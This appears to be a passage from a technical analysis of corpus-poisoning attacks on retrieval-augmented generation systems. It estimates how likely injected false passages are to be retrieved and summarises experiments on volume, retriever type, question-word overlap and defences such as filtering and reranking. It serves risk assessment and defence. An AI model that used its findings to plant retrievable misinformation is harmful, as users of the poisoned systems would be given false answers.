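Passages produced in bulk tend to resemble one another. An attacker might make 1,000 passages by filling in 20 templates with different dates and street names. If all passages from one template get almost the same score for any question, they are retrieved or missed together, and the 1,000 passages act like 20 independent draws. With p = 0.001, exposure is then 1 − 0.999^20, or 2%, while the simple formula gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

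The expected number of passages above the threshold is one in both cases, but near-duplicates make retrieval less likely and can fill more of the k places when it happens. With independent passages, some questions have one or two above the threshold and many have none. With 20 templates, 98% of questions have none and nearly all the others have 50. The condition for j passages determines how many of those 50 reach the model. If their common score only just beats C(k), one of them is retrieved. If it beats C(1), they fill all k places and the model receives no clean passages.

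Passages made from a real template fall between exact copies and independent texts. The next table uses a simple model in which the template accounts for part of the variation in scores and the rest differs from passage to passage. The model has 1,000 passages from 20 templates, as before, with normally distributed scores and p = 0.001.

| Share of score variance due to the template | Exposure | Equivalent number of independent passages |
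|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 44% | 580 |
| 90% | 12% | 130 |
| All | 2% | 20 |

Moderate similarity among the passages lowers the attacker's odds less than one might expect. Even when half of the variance comes from the template, the passages are equivalent to 580 independent ones. This agrees with a long-known result, cited in *Extreme-Value Analysis of Standardized Gaussian Increments* (2007), that the limiting distribution for the maximum of independent normal draws also applies to dependent ones if the dependence is weak enough. An assessor should therefore be slow to dismiss a batch because its passages look alike, since the odds depend on whether their scores move together for the questions that residents ask.

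Splitting pages also creates dependence. Because neighbouring passages overlap, two from the same page are worth less than two from separate pages.

The independence formula can greatly overestimate the benefit of adding passages. When Sung and colleagues added a single passage containing the full question to NFCorpus, it entered the combined retriever's top ten for 88.9% of questions. If p had been 0.889 for every question and the passages independent, all five of five such passages would have missed the top ten for only about two questions in 100,000. Measured exposure with five passages was 91.0%, so they all missed for 9.0% of questions. The passages were far from independent because they contained the same question text, and p varied because the top ten was harder to enter for some questions than for others.

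### Questions with different odds

A passage about departure times may have a good chance of being retrieved for "When is the last boat?" and no chance for "Can I take a dog on the ferry?" Suppose p is 0.01 for half of the residents' questions and 0 for the other half. At m = 500, exposure is 99% in the first half and 0% in the second, so about 50% overall. The simple formula gives 92% when applied to the average p of 0.005.

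Using the average p always overstates exposure when p varies across questions. At m = 500, raising p from 0 to 0.005 increases a question's exposure from 0% to 92%, but raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 adds only 7 points, so the gain in the half of questions with higher p can't offset the loss in the other half. The error persists with more passages. At 5,000, exposure is still 50%, but the formula gives practically 100%.

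The right order is to calculate exposure for each question and then take the average:

exposure = the mean over all questions q of 1 − (1 − p_q)^m,

where p_q is the single-passage rate for question q. Suppose p_q is 0.01 for a tenth of the questions and 0.0001 for the rest. A thousand passages reach nearly all of the first group and about 9.5% of the second, which makes 19% overall. The average p would suggest 66%. In this example, exposure climbs quickly to around 10% as the easy questions fill up, and then much more slowly. A curve that flattens early can therefore rise again with enough volume, because harder questions remain that are not impossible.

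Azzopardi and Vinay introduced retrievability, now an established measure in information retrieval. *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2022) describes it as roughly the number of queries for which a document ranks within a chosen cutoff. Dividing it by the total number of queries gives that document's average success rate. The same average can produce very different exposure, meaning the share of questions for which at least one injected passage is retrieved. Suppose each of 100 injected passages makes the top-k for 5 out of 1,000 test questions. Exposure is 0.5% if those are the same five questions for every passage, and 50% if no two passages share a question.

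### Clean passages on the same topic

The entry threshold rises when there are more good clean passages about a subject. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer, in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, discuss the related observation that the share of relevant documents in the first k results increases with the size of the collection. They attribute this to search systems ranking documents by likely relevance. A larger collection has more relevant documents that could fill the same k places.

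The effect is easiest to calculate when injected and clean passages on a topic are equally relevant. The ranking among them is then a matter of chance, as if someone had picked k of them at random. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) uses the formula for such random picks as a baseline for judging retrieval systems. For c clean passages on the topic and m injected ones, the chance that all k picks are clean is

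c / (c + m) × (c − 1) / (c + m − 1) × …, with k factors,

and exposure is one minus this product. With 200 clean passages about the ferry, 100 injected ones and k = 5, the product is 200/300 × 199/299 × 198/298 × 197/297 × 196/296 = 0.13, so exposure is 87%. With 2,000 clean passages it is 22%. The attacker would need about 1,000 injected passages to get back to 87%.

In this model, a single injected passage would enter the top five with probability 5/201, or 2.5%. Using that as p in the simple formula gives 92% instead of 87%. The difference again comes from uneven questions, since some have a lower threshold than others by chance.

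Clean material protects more when it is more relevant than the injected passages. The next table assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and again uses k = 5.

| Mean score of injected passages | Needed for 50% exposure with 200 clean passages | Needed with 2,000 clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the clean mean | 4 | 19 |
| Equal to the clean mean | 27 | 280 |
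| 1 standard deviation below the clean mean | 450 | 9,900 |

With ten times as much clean material, the attacker has to inject about 5 times as many passages in the first row, 10 times as many in the second and 22 times as many in the third. If a corpus has only a handful of passages about a town's ferry, even mediocre false ones can easily be retrieved. On a well-covered topic, it is hard to get false passages retrieved unless they are good imitations.

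Copies of clean passages also raise the threshold, although they add no information. If every clean passage appears twice, the new fifth-best clean score is the old third-best. Pereira and colleagues tested a similar case by adding a second database with an unpoisoned copy of the same dataset. In their regression, having two databases moved the poisoned passage down 1.69 places in the ranking. It usually stayed in the top-k anyway, plausibly because their poisoned passages included the question's own words and scored comfortably above the threshold.

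An index may also grow while the proportion of injected passages stays the same. In *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*, Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003) found that the relevant share of the top results typically increases as a collection grows but can level off, depending on the score distributions. The same mathematics applies to injected and clean passages. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the group with the higher mean fills a growing share of the top-k as the index grows. If the scores have exponential tails of equal steepness, each group's share levels off. Growth alone therefore doesn't dilute an attack whose passages are more relevant than the clean ones.

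Adding clean passages on other subjects lowers the poison fraction but hardly changes the odds that an injected passage is retrieved. A million more passages like the one on the museum's opening hours would leave the threshold for the winter ferry question where it is, unless a rare one happened to score well or the additions shifted BM25's word weights.

Some formal proofs also start from the poison fraction. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves in an appendix that the expected number of poisoned texts among the retrieved candidates is at most the number of candidates multiplied by the poisoned share of the database. This bound does not yet account for the defence's filters, and it holds if the retriever picks poisoned texts no more often than a random draw would. In the SciFact test by Sung and colleagues, a random draw of ten passages would have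 contained 0.01 injected passages on average, but the combined retriever's top ten contained all five.

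## What raises or lowers the chance of a single passage

The chance that a single injected passage is retrieved, p, depends on the passage's score and the score it needs to enter the results. The passage's score depends on its wording, the retriever and how software splits documents. The score it needs depends on the number of results returned, the competing clean passages and any shortcuts used in the search.

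Experiments with fitted passages still show which factors matter, although a factor's effect may be stronger or weaker on loosely relevant text.

### Words from the question

Sung and colleagues varied how much of the question the attacker knows. They wrote up to five passages for each of 300 questions from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus. Each passage contained either the whole question or two or four of its words, followed by sample text from a prompt-injection test set. Common words such as "the" didn't count, nor did words that never appear in the clean documents. The retrievers were BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA, an older method that builds embeddings from which words occur together), a hybrid of the two, and BGE-small, a modern embedding model.

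The table shows the hybrid's results with five passages per question and randomly chosen words. Long questions have at least eight words that count.

| Questions | Words that count, on average | Share known with two words | Exposure | Share known with four words | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long ones | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
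| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

For the long questions, two words out of about eleven got a passage into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words did so 89.5% of the time. These are exposures for five passages, so each lies between the average p of the five and five times that average. The average p is therefore between 7.9% and 39.5% with two words, and between 17.9% and 89.5% with four. It is probably near the upper limit in both cases, because passages that share the same question words tend to succeed or fail together.

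In the NFCorpus row, two words were nearly always enough, but the questions are so short that two words gave the attacker every word that counts in 57.6% of them, and four words did so in 90.7%. The row therefore shows what happens when the attacker knows almost the whole question. The long SciFact questions are a better guide to partial knowledge.

An attacker who knows only the topic will match some of the question's words by chance. "When does the last ferry leave in winter?" has about four meaningful words, and most pages about winter crossings contain two of them, "ferry" and "winter". But many of the town's own documents contain them too. SciFact is a small collection, and probably few of its documents contain the technical terms used in its questions. Sharing two words with the question would likely help a passage less in a large index on a popular subject than in SciFact.

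A passage can also answer a question without repeating it. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the five poisoned passages per question released with *PoisonedRAG*, with and without the question's text. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.68 million passages, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 79% of the target questions when the passages included the question's text and 56% when they didn't. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents to answer, the figures were 89% and 86%. Even without the question's text, each passage was written to support a wrong answer to that particular question.

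Text unrelated to the question is far less likely to be retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues inserted one block of commands into 11 collections and asked 100 questions of each. Without added words to match the question, the block never ranked in the top five results.

### Filters that count shared words

Because words shared with the question raise p so much, an operator might reject passages that contain too many of them. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that measures the percentage of the question's words found in each passage, giving rare words more weight. Rejecting passages that scored 95% or higher kept every full-question passage out of the hybrid's top ten.

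The filter reduced ranking quality more when questions were short. Sung and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG, a score that reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first. With no attack under way, the filter lowered the score from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus, where questions are shorter. Any good passage is likely to contain both words of a two-word question, so the filter discards it too. A limit of 40% cut exposure from four-word passages to 5.3% on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus, but it also lowered nDCG without an attack to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search nearly useless. Loosely relevant passages share no more words with a question than clean ones do, so this kind of filter can't identify them.

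Diversity reranking with maximal marginal relevance did not change exposure, which stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. The method picks the highest-scoring passage first and then favours passages that differ from those already picked, so an injected passage that ranks first always keeps its place. Ranking quality under attack improved on SciFact, from 0.183 to 0.234, which suggests that relevant documents replaced some near-copies.

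### Passages written for other questions

In the isolated runs described so far, the only injected passages in the index were those written for the question under test. Sung and colleagues also ran a shared test, which put the injected passages for all questions into one index. The SciFact index then held 1,500 injected passages (22.45% of the index), and the NFCorpus index held 1,615 (30.77%).

The shared test gives a rough value of p for passages written for other questions. On SciFact, the hybrid's top ten contained an average of 6.34 injected passages. At most five were written for the question being asked, so at least 1.34 came from the 1,495 written for other questions. On average, each of those 1,495 had at least a 0.09% chance of entering the top ten. The same calculation gives at least 0.14% for LSA on both collections and at least 0.03% for BM25 on NFCorpus.

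These rates are hundreds of times lower than those for fitted passages, but volume can make up for that. At p = 0.09%, the independence formula gives 1,000 passages an exposure of 59%. The real figure would be lower, because these passages are not independent and p varies between questions. But p could be higher in an index without the question's own passages, which already held up to half of the ten places.

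The share of SciFact questions with at least one relevant document in the hybrid's top ten also fell further in the shared runs, to 41.0%, compared with 54.7% in the isolated runs.

On NFCorpus, the share of questions for which BM25 retrieved a passage injected for that question unexpectedly rose from 87.6% in the isolated runs to 97.2% in the shared ones. Adding competing passages can't improve a passage's rank if all scores stay fixed, so a more likely cause is a difference in word statistics between the two sets of runs. The gap between them may therefore not come from the added passages alone.

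### The rest of the passage

A relevant sentence usually appears among other text, which can make the passage's embedding less similar to the question's. To measure this, Sung and colleagues replaced the prompt-injection text with equally long extracts from irrelevant documents in the same collection. On NFCorpus, exposure was 13.3 percentage points lower with LSA and 3.4 points lower with the hybrid. BM25's ranking quality hardly changed. BGE-small retrieved a passage for every NFCorpus question when the passages contained only the question, and for 98.8% when they also contained the prompt-injection text. A false departure time in a general article about the harbour therefore tends to have a lower p than the same claim in a short notice.

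The position of the sentence also matters. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based retrievers consistently favour information at the beginning of a document. When a long page is split into passages, a claim from the middle of the page can end up in the first line of a passage, where it has more effect on retrieval.

Many retrievers also have a bias towards machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared human passages with machine-written versions of the same content, using 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They measured each group's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks. The five retrievers trained mainly on pairs of questions and relevant passages all favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset, though some of the differences were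 not statistically significant. In the most extreme case, machine-written passages had a weighted share of 67%.

Among the general-purpose embedding models that many RAG systems use, GTE mostly ranked machine-written text higher, BCE mostly ranked human text higher, and BGE's results varied by dataset. To test the cause, Huang and colleagues trained three retrievers further on labelled search results, and all three then ranked machine-written text higher than before. The researchers attribute the bias to the training data, in which relevant passages tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest. An attacker who uses a language model to write passages cheaply may therefore also gain a small ranking advantage, depending on the operator's retriever.

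### The type of retriever

Sung and colleagues tested four retrievers with five full-question passages and the prompt-injection text. On SciFact, all four had 100% exposure. On NFCorpus, exposure was 82.4% for LSA, 87.6% for BM25, 91.0% for the hybrid and 98.8% for BGE-small.

The hybrid combines ranks instead of scores. Each passage receives

1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + LSA rank),

and a method that doesn't place the passage among its first 100 contributes nothing. A passage that BM25 ranks first and LSA leaves out earns 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that both methods rank 50th earns 2/110, or 0.0182, and finishes ahead of it. This rule favours text that is moderately relevant by both measures over text that only repeats the right keywords.

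Pereira and colleagues tested every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of databases, two passage lengths, two overlaps and two language models, for a total of 432 configurations. They then used linear regression to estimate the average effect of each design choice. The next table gives the five largest effects on exposure and on the poisoned passage's position in the ranking. For position, a positive number means a lower place. A dash means the effect was not among the five largest.

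| Change | Exposure, in percentage points | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 to a graph-based retriever | −17.0 | +0.48 |
| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −10.3 | +0.34 |
| k = 2 to k = 5 | +9.2 | +0.82 |
| k = 2 to k = 3 | +4.2 | – |
| BM25 to an embedding model (BGE) | −4.0 | – |
| One database to two | – | +1.69 |
| Poison in two databases instead of one | – | −1.58 |

The graph-based retriever follows connections between related documents instead of relying on similarity alone. A newly added passage may have few connections, which could explain the lower exposure. The difference averaged −17 points but varied widely between datasets. On HotpotQA, exposure was high with every retriever and close to its maximum at the larger values of k. The graph-based retriever's advantage was greatest on MS MARCO, a set of questions about web passages.

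The two studies' results for embedding models conflict. BGE had lower exposure than BM25 in the regression, but BGE-small had higher exposure than BM25 on NFCorpus. Differences between the passages may explain this. Pereira and colleagues had a language model write paragraphs that open with the question and repeat its key terms, which suits a keyword method like BM25. Neither result shows which retriever is safer against loosely relevant text. An embedding model doesn't need shared words, so its p could well be higher than BM25's when an attacker has to guess the wording.

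The regression's results also may not fully apply to other systems. All 432 configurations used the same 100 pairs of questions, chosen for being similar across the two datasets, so testing many configurations adds little certainty about other questions. The tests stopped at k = 5 and did not include a hybrid retriever or a reranker.

### Depth and competing sources

A larger k raises p because it lowers the entry threshold. In the ferry index, the clean scores in third, fourth and fifth place are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62. If injected passages score 0.54 on average with a standard deviation of 0.08, p is 0.13% at k = 3, 2.3% at k = 4 and 16% at k = 5. These steps are large because the index holds only six clean passages, and neighbouring scores lie closer together in a large index. In the earlier example with 200 equally relevant clean passages, p rises from 2.5% at k = 5 to 10% at k = 20.

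In that case, p grows in proportion to k. The 9.2-point increase that Pereira and colleagues found is modest by comparison, because their passages usually beat the threshold at k = 2 already. Experiments with fitted passages overstate p, but they probably understate the relative increase in p that a loosely relevant passage gets from a larger k.

Poisoning the second database as well moved the poisoned passage back up by 1.58 places, which nearly cancelled the benefit of the clean copy. An operator who adds a mirror of an open wiki as a second source can expect the same, since the mirror copies whatever outsiders have added.

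Chang and colleagues directly measured the entry threshold, which is the similarity between a question and its fifth-best clean passage. They used passages that an algorithm had optimised for each question. On NFCorpus, where the threshold averaged about 0.64, every optimised passage entered the top five. On MS MARCO, the threshold averaged 0.75 for questions where the passage got in and 0.82 where it didn't. Success had no visible relation to collection size, even though the largest collection had 8.8 million documents. This agrees with the calculation that clean passages on other subjects hardly affect p.

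### Splitting and reranking

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* tested three existing attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, on three question sets and six language models. When the system retrieved whole documents in a single step, 84% to 96% of the targeted questions received the attacker's answer. When the system split the documents and reranked the results, the range fell to 12% to 37%. For *PoisonedRAG* alone, it fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. The paper also presents an attack designed for such systems that kept most of its success, so splitting and reranking can't be relied on against a skilled attacker.

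These figures count answers, so the drop in exposure could be larger or smaller. The comparison also adds splitting and reranking together, so it can't show how much each contributes. For splitting alone, the paper compares how similar a document's best piece and the whole document are to the question. With pieces of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the best piece retained a median of 30% to 34% of the whole document's similarity, depending on the attack. With pieces of 512 characters, it retained roughly 70%, the level at which, according to the paper, rerankers reliably keep a piece.

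The loss at 128 characters is surprising for *PoisonedRAG* because its passages begin with the question, and a piece that contains the whole question should score very well, as the question-only passages did with BGE-small. Until someone replicates the result, an assessor shouldn't count on splitting to weaken a passage by that much.

Pereira and colleagues found almost no effect from passage length, with no consistent change in exposure between 512 and 768 tokens or between overlaps of 64 and 100. Their poisoned texts were single paragraphs, which probably fitted in one passage at either length. Common settings are closer to these lengths than to 128 characters, so splitting is unlikely to break up a short false notice. Splitting may even help a long page get retrieved, because it separates the two passages about departure times from the five about the harbour's history.

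Rerankers give higher ranks to passages that directly answer the question, which should remove many loosely relevant ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Passages with the two lowest of four relevance grades made up about 8% of the retriever's top five and 12% of its top ten, and reranking lowered their share at every depth. But none of those passages was malicious. A passage that states a false departure time still answers a question about departures, so relevance alone gives a reranker no basis for ranking it below the real timetable.

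### Approximate search

Comparing a question with every passage takes too long in a large index, so many systems search only part of it. The type that Mohanty and colleagues used groups similar passages into cells in advance and searches only the cells closest to the question. Their index of Natural Questions had 6,550 cells. Searching one cell found 72% of the five best passages, searching four found 91%, and searching 16 found 98%. Searching 32 did not improve on this.

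If the search misses a good clean passage, the entry threshold falls. Suppose a search of the ferry index at k = 3 misses the notice on cancellations, which scores 0.90. The threshold then drops from 0.78, the score of the summer timetable, to 0.70, the score of the passage on fares. For injected passages with a mean score of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.08, p rises from 0.13% to 2.3%. Missing one of the best clean passages lowers the threshold as much as raising k by one. At k = 5, a search that finds 98% of the best passages misses about one passage every ten questions, so the average effect is small, but a search that finds 72% misses 1.4 passages per question.

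Mohanty and colleagues express the effect as a change in the poisoned share of the retrieved passages. If n injected passages reach the top-k and the search finds a fraction r of the clean ones that belong there, the share is

n / (n + r × (k − n)).

With n = 1, k = 5 and r = 0.72, this gives 26% instead of 20%. The formula treats each missed passage as an empty place. A search that still returns five passages would fill that place with a weaker clean passage or another injected one, so the lower threshold of 20% describes it better.

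The formula also assumes that the search never misses an injected passage. That is reasonable for a passage written to lie close to the question, but a loosely relevant passage lies further away and may well be in a cell that the search skips, which lowers its p. A faster, less exact search could therefore help or hurt an attacker who poisons by volume, and the only way to find out which is to test it on the real index.

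### The size of each effect

The fourth column shows which results come from passages written for the question. The exposure and success rates in those rows overstate p for loosely relevant text. Only the rows on off-topic text and on passages for other questions measure retrieval of injected text that wasn't tailored to the question.

| Factor | Effect on p | Size of effect | Written for the question? | Source |
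|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the question's words | Raises | Exposure 39.5% with two words, 89.5% with four (long questions, five passages) | Yes | Sung and colleagues |
| Leaving out the question's text | Lowers | Attacker's answer falls from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, 89% to 86% on HotpotQA | Yes | Mohanty and colleagues |
| Off-topic text | Lowers | Never in the top five, in 11 collections | No | Chang and colleagues |
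| Text written for another question in the same field | Lowers | At least 0.03% to 0.14% per passage, top ten | No | Calculated from Sung and colleagues |
| Unrelated text from the same collection in the passage | Lowers, with semantic ranking | 3.4 to 13.3 points less exposure than with prompt-injection text | Yes | Sung and colleagues |
| Relevant sentence near the start | Raises | Consistent across embedding-based retrievers | No injected passages | *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* |
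| Machine-written text | Raises with some retrievers | Up to 67% of weighted top-five places | No injected passages | Huang and colleagues |
| Embedding model instead of BM25 | Unclear | 4.0 points less exposure in one study, 11.2 points more in the other | Yes | Pereira and colleagues; Sung and colleagues |
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | Lowers | 17.0 points less exposure | Yes | Pereira and colleagues |
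| Larger k | Raises | 9.2 points more exposure from k = 2 to k = 5 | Yes | Pereira and colleagues |
| Clean copy of the collection | Lowers | Poisoned passage 1.69 places lower | Yes | Pereira and colleagues |
| Stronger clean passages on the topic | Lowers | Threshold 0.75 where passages got in, 0.82 where they failed (MS MARCO) | Yes, optimised | Chang and colleagues |
| Passage length of 512 or 768 tokens | Little or none | No consistent change | Yes | Pereira and colleagues |
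| Splitting and reranking together | Lowers | Attacker's answer falls from 84–96% to 12–37% | Yes | *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* |
| Less exact search | Raises for fitted passages, unclear for loose ones | Poisoned share 26% instead of 20% when the search finds 72% of the best passages | Yes, by formula | Mohanty and colleagues |

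## What experiments find as the number of injected passages grows

The formula for exposure, 1 − (1 − p)^m, assumes that the injected passages are independent and that each has the same chance of being retrieved for every question. Two studies allow a direct check because both injected 10 passages, then 50, and counted how many questions each batch reached. Other experiments varied the number of passages written for a single question, the size of the collection, or the poison fraction.

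### Passages optimised for groups of questions

In the older of the two studies, a 2023 attack, Zhong and colleagues sorted the training questions of Natural Questions into groups of similar questions, one group for each passage they planned to inject. For each group, they took an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and replaced its tokens one at a time, using the retriever's parameters to find replacements that raised the passage's average score for the group. They added these passages to the full collection of 2.7 million passages and asked 3,452 new questions. A second run used MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages and 6,980 new questions.

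The table gives exposure in the top 20, in percent. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO. DPR-nq, DPR-mul and ANCE were trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages.

| Retriever | MS MARCO, 1 passage | 10 | 50 | Natural Questions, 1 passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 75.2 | 92.2 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
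| Contriever-ms | 2.4 | 20.9 | 34.9 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.1 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

A single passage was almost useless against every retriever except Contriever, but exposure rose steadily with the number of passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, exposure on Natural Questions reached at least 50% for all of these retrievers. The attack was slow to prepare because each passage needed its own optimisation run on a graphics processor. An attacker who uses a language model to write ordinary pages doesn't need these runs.

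Contriever did so badly because it scores passages by inner product, which grows with the size of the numbers in an embedding as well as with how well the embedding matches the question. If the injected ferry passage had the embedding (1.2, 1.2) instead of (0.6, 0.6), it would score 1.68 for the winter question and 1.20 for the July question, and rank first for both. The optimised passages had unusually large embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues capped the size of all embeddings, exposure with 50 passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Ordinary prose doesn't have such large embeddings, so Contriever's results are a poor guide to poisoning by volume.

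The experiments also tested ColBERT, which stores an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole passage. Fifty injected passages gave an exposure of 11.5% on Natural Questions, or 20.1% when each passage was five times as long.

Exposure on BM25 was 0% for both the 50 passages optimised for Contriever and the 50 optimised for BM25 itself. When optimising for BM25, the method produced passages that repeated a single word. A passage that matches one word of a question ranks below clean passages that match several. The result shows a weakness of the method, because BM25 readily retrieved the full-question passages in the tests by Sung and colleagues.

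### Retrievers built on language models

Many newer embedding models are adapted from large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six of these and on two models of the older type, Contriever and BGE-M3. They kept the main features of the design, including 50-token passages, one group of questions per passage and a top-20 cutoff. They ran every test five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

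| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 passages | 50 | MS MARCO, 10 | 50 | HotpotQA, 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 | 94.8 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
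| DIVER | 10.6 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 24.1 |

The newer models were less vulnerable to the attack, although Linq's exposure still reached 43.8% on HotpotQA. Within one family, larger models also seem less vulnerable. With 50 passages on HotpotQA, exposure was 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.0% for the largest.

No injected passage reached the top 20 with GTE, and Li and colleagues could not establish why. They tested two possible explanations by altering a small Qwen3 model, but neither change made it consistently more robust.

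The results also depend on the details of the attack. With 10 passages on MS MARCO, Contriever's exposure was 92.2% in the 2023 study and 49.0% in the 2026 one. The 2026 figure comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, too small to explain the difference.

Li and colleagues then injected passages optimised for one retriever into the index of another. They tried every pairing of the eight retrievers on all three question sets, with 50 passages each time, and exposure never reached 1%. An outsider who doesn't know which retriever the harbour town uses would therefore gain almost nothing from this method. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who first trains a good imitation of the target retriever might do much better.

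None of these figures measures resistance to ordinary prose. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a model also called GTE mostly ranked machine-written text above human text. A score of 0% against optimised passages is therefore no reason to expect 0% against fluent pages about the ferry.

### Comparing the formula with the data

Suppose a batch of 10 passages has an exposure of E. The batch misses a share 1 − E of the questions. If the formula holds, five such batches all miss (1 − E)^5 of them, so the predicted exposure for 50 passages is

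1 − (1 − E)^5.

For DPR-nq on Natural Questions, E is 3.8%, so the prediction is 1 − 0.962^5, or 17.6%. Zhong and colleagues measured 18.8%. The next table compares predictions with results for some of the other retrievers. The figures for ANCE, DPR and Contriever-ms come from Zhong and colleagues, and the rest from Li and colleagues.

| Retriever and questions | Measured with 10 | Predicted for 50 | Measured with 50 |
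|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-nq, Natural Questions | 3.8% | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| ANCE, MS MARCO | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| ANCE, Natural Questions | 14.7% | 54.8% | 34.3% |
| Contriever-ms, Natural Questions | 52.5% | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| Contriever-ms, MS MARCO | 20.9% | 69.0% | 34.9% |
| Linq, HotpotQA | 15.6% | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| DIVER, MS MARCO | 5.6% | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| BGE-M3, MS MARCO | 0.6% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
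| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 0.8% | 3.9% | 11.0% |

The two studies cover 31 combinations of retriever and question set, not counting those with GTE. The prediction is too high in 22 of them, by up to a factor of three, and too low in the other nine. In all nine, the batch of 10 had reached fewer than 4% of the questions.

Differences in how easily injected passages reach each question can explain the overestimates, since the first 10 passages reach mostly the easiest questions. ANCE's two results on Natural Questions fit a simple version of this idea, in which about 37% of the questions can be reached and the rest cannot. Each batch of 10 passages would then reach about 39% of the reachable questions.

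But exposure in that version could not exceed 37%, and Zhong and colleagues measured at least 50% with 500 passages. Their passages must therefore have been retrieved for some of the questions that had looked impossible.

Variation among the questions can't explain the nine underestimates, because it only pushes the prediction too high. The likely cause is that the researchers made each passage to match its own group of questions, rather than drawing passages at random from one source. In Natural Questions, the average group held about 13,300 training questions with 10 passages and about 2,700 with 50. Questions in the smaller groups were more alike, so one passage could match them better, and adding passages therefore raised p as well as m.

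The step from one passage to ten shows how strong this effect can be. With Contriever-ms on Natural Questions, a single passage optimised for all the questions at once had an exposure of 0.5%. Ten passages of that quality would reach 4.9% according to the formula, but ten specialised ones reached 52.5%. The prediction for DPR-nq may therefore have matched the result closely by coincidence, because the effects of uneven questions and better-fitting passages cancelled out.

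Zhong and colleagues also tested whether passages are retrieved for questions outside their own group. They assigned each test question to a group and inserted only that group's passage. With Contriever on Natural Questions, exposure was 94.2%, compared with 99.4% when all 50 passages were in the index. The difference was much larger on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers that was not used to optimise the passages. Exposure there was 28.6% with only the assigned passage and 76.1% with all 50. The number of passages matters more when none of them fits a question well. Contriever's tendency to favour large embeddings probably exaggerates the SCIDOCS result, but this part of the experiment most resembles poisoning by volume.

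Passages from a single source, such as one website with many similar pages, lack the extra gain from specialisation, so uneven questions and near-duplicates both make the formula overestimate. If a trial batch reaches 10% of the questions, the formula gives a probable ceiling for a larger batch of the same kind. It can't give one if the trial reaches no questions. For example, Linq's exposure on MS MARCO was 0.0% with 10 passages but 0.7% with 50.

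### Several passages for one question

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three sets, injecting five passages per question that all supported the same wrong answer. The system retrieved five passages per question with Contriever, and the language model PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly.

In the main version of the attack, each passage also contains the question. A comparison version, called disinformation, leaves the question out. The "retrieved" columns show the average percentage of the five injected passages that reached the top five. The "wrong answer" columns show the attack success rate.

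| Question set | Clean passages | With the question: retrieved | Wrong answer | Without the question: retrieved | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% | 48% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% | 36% | 57% |

The disinformation version is closer to what an outsider might publish, because its passages are plain prose that makes a false claim. Its retrieval rate directly measures the average p, which was 48% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 36% on MS MARCO. HotpotQA's questions name several specific people or things, and any passage that answers one probably repeats most of those names. Mohanty and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own system.

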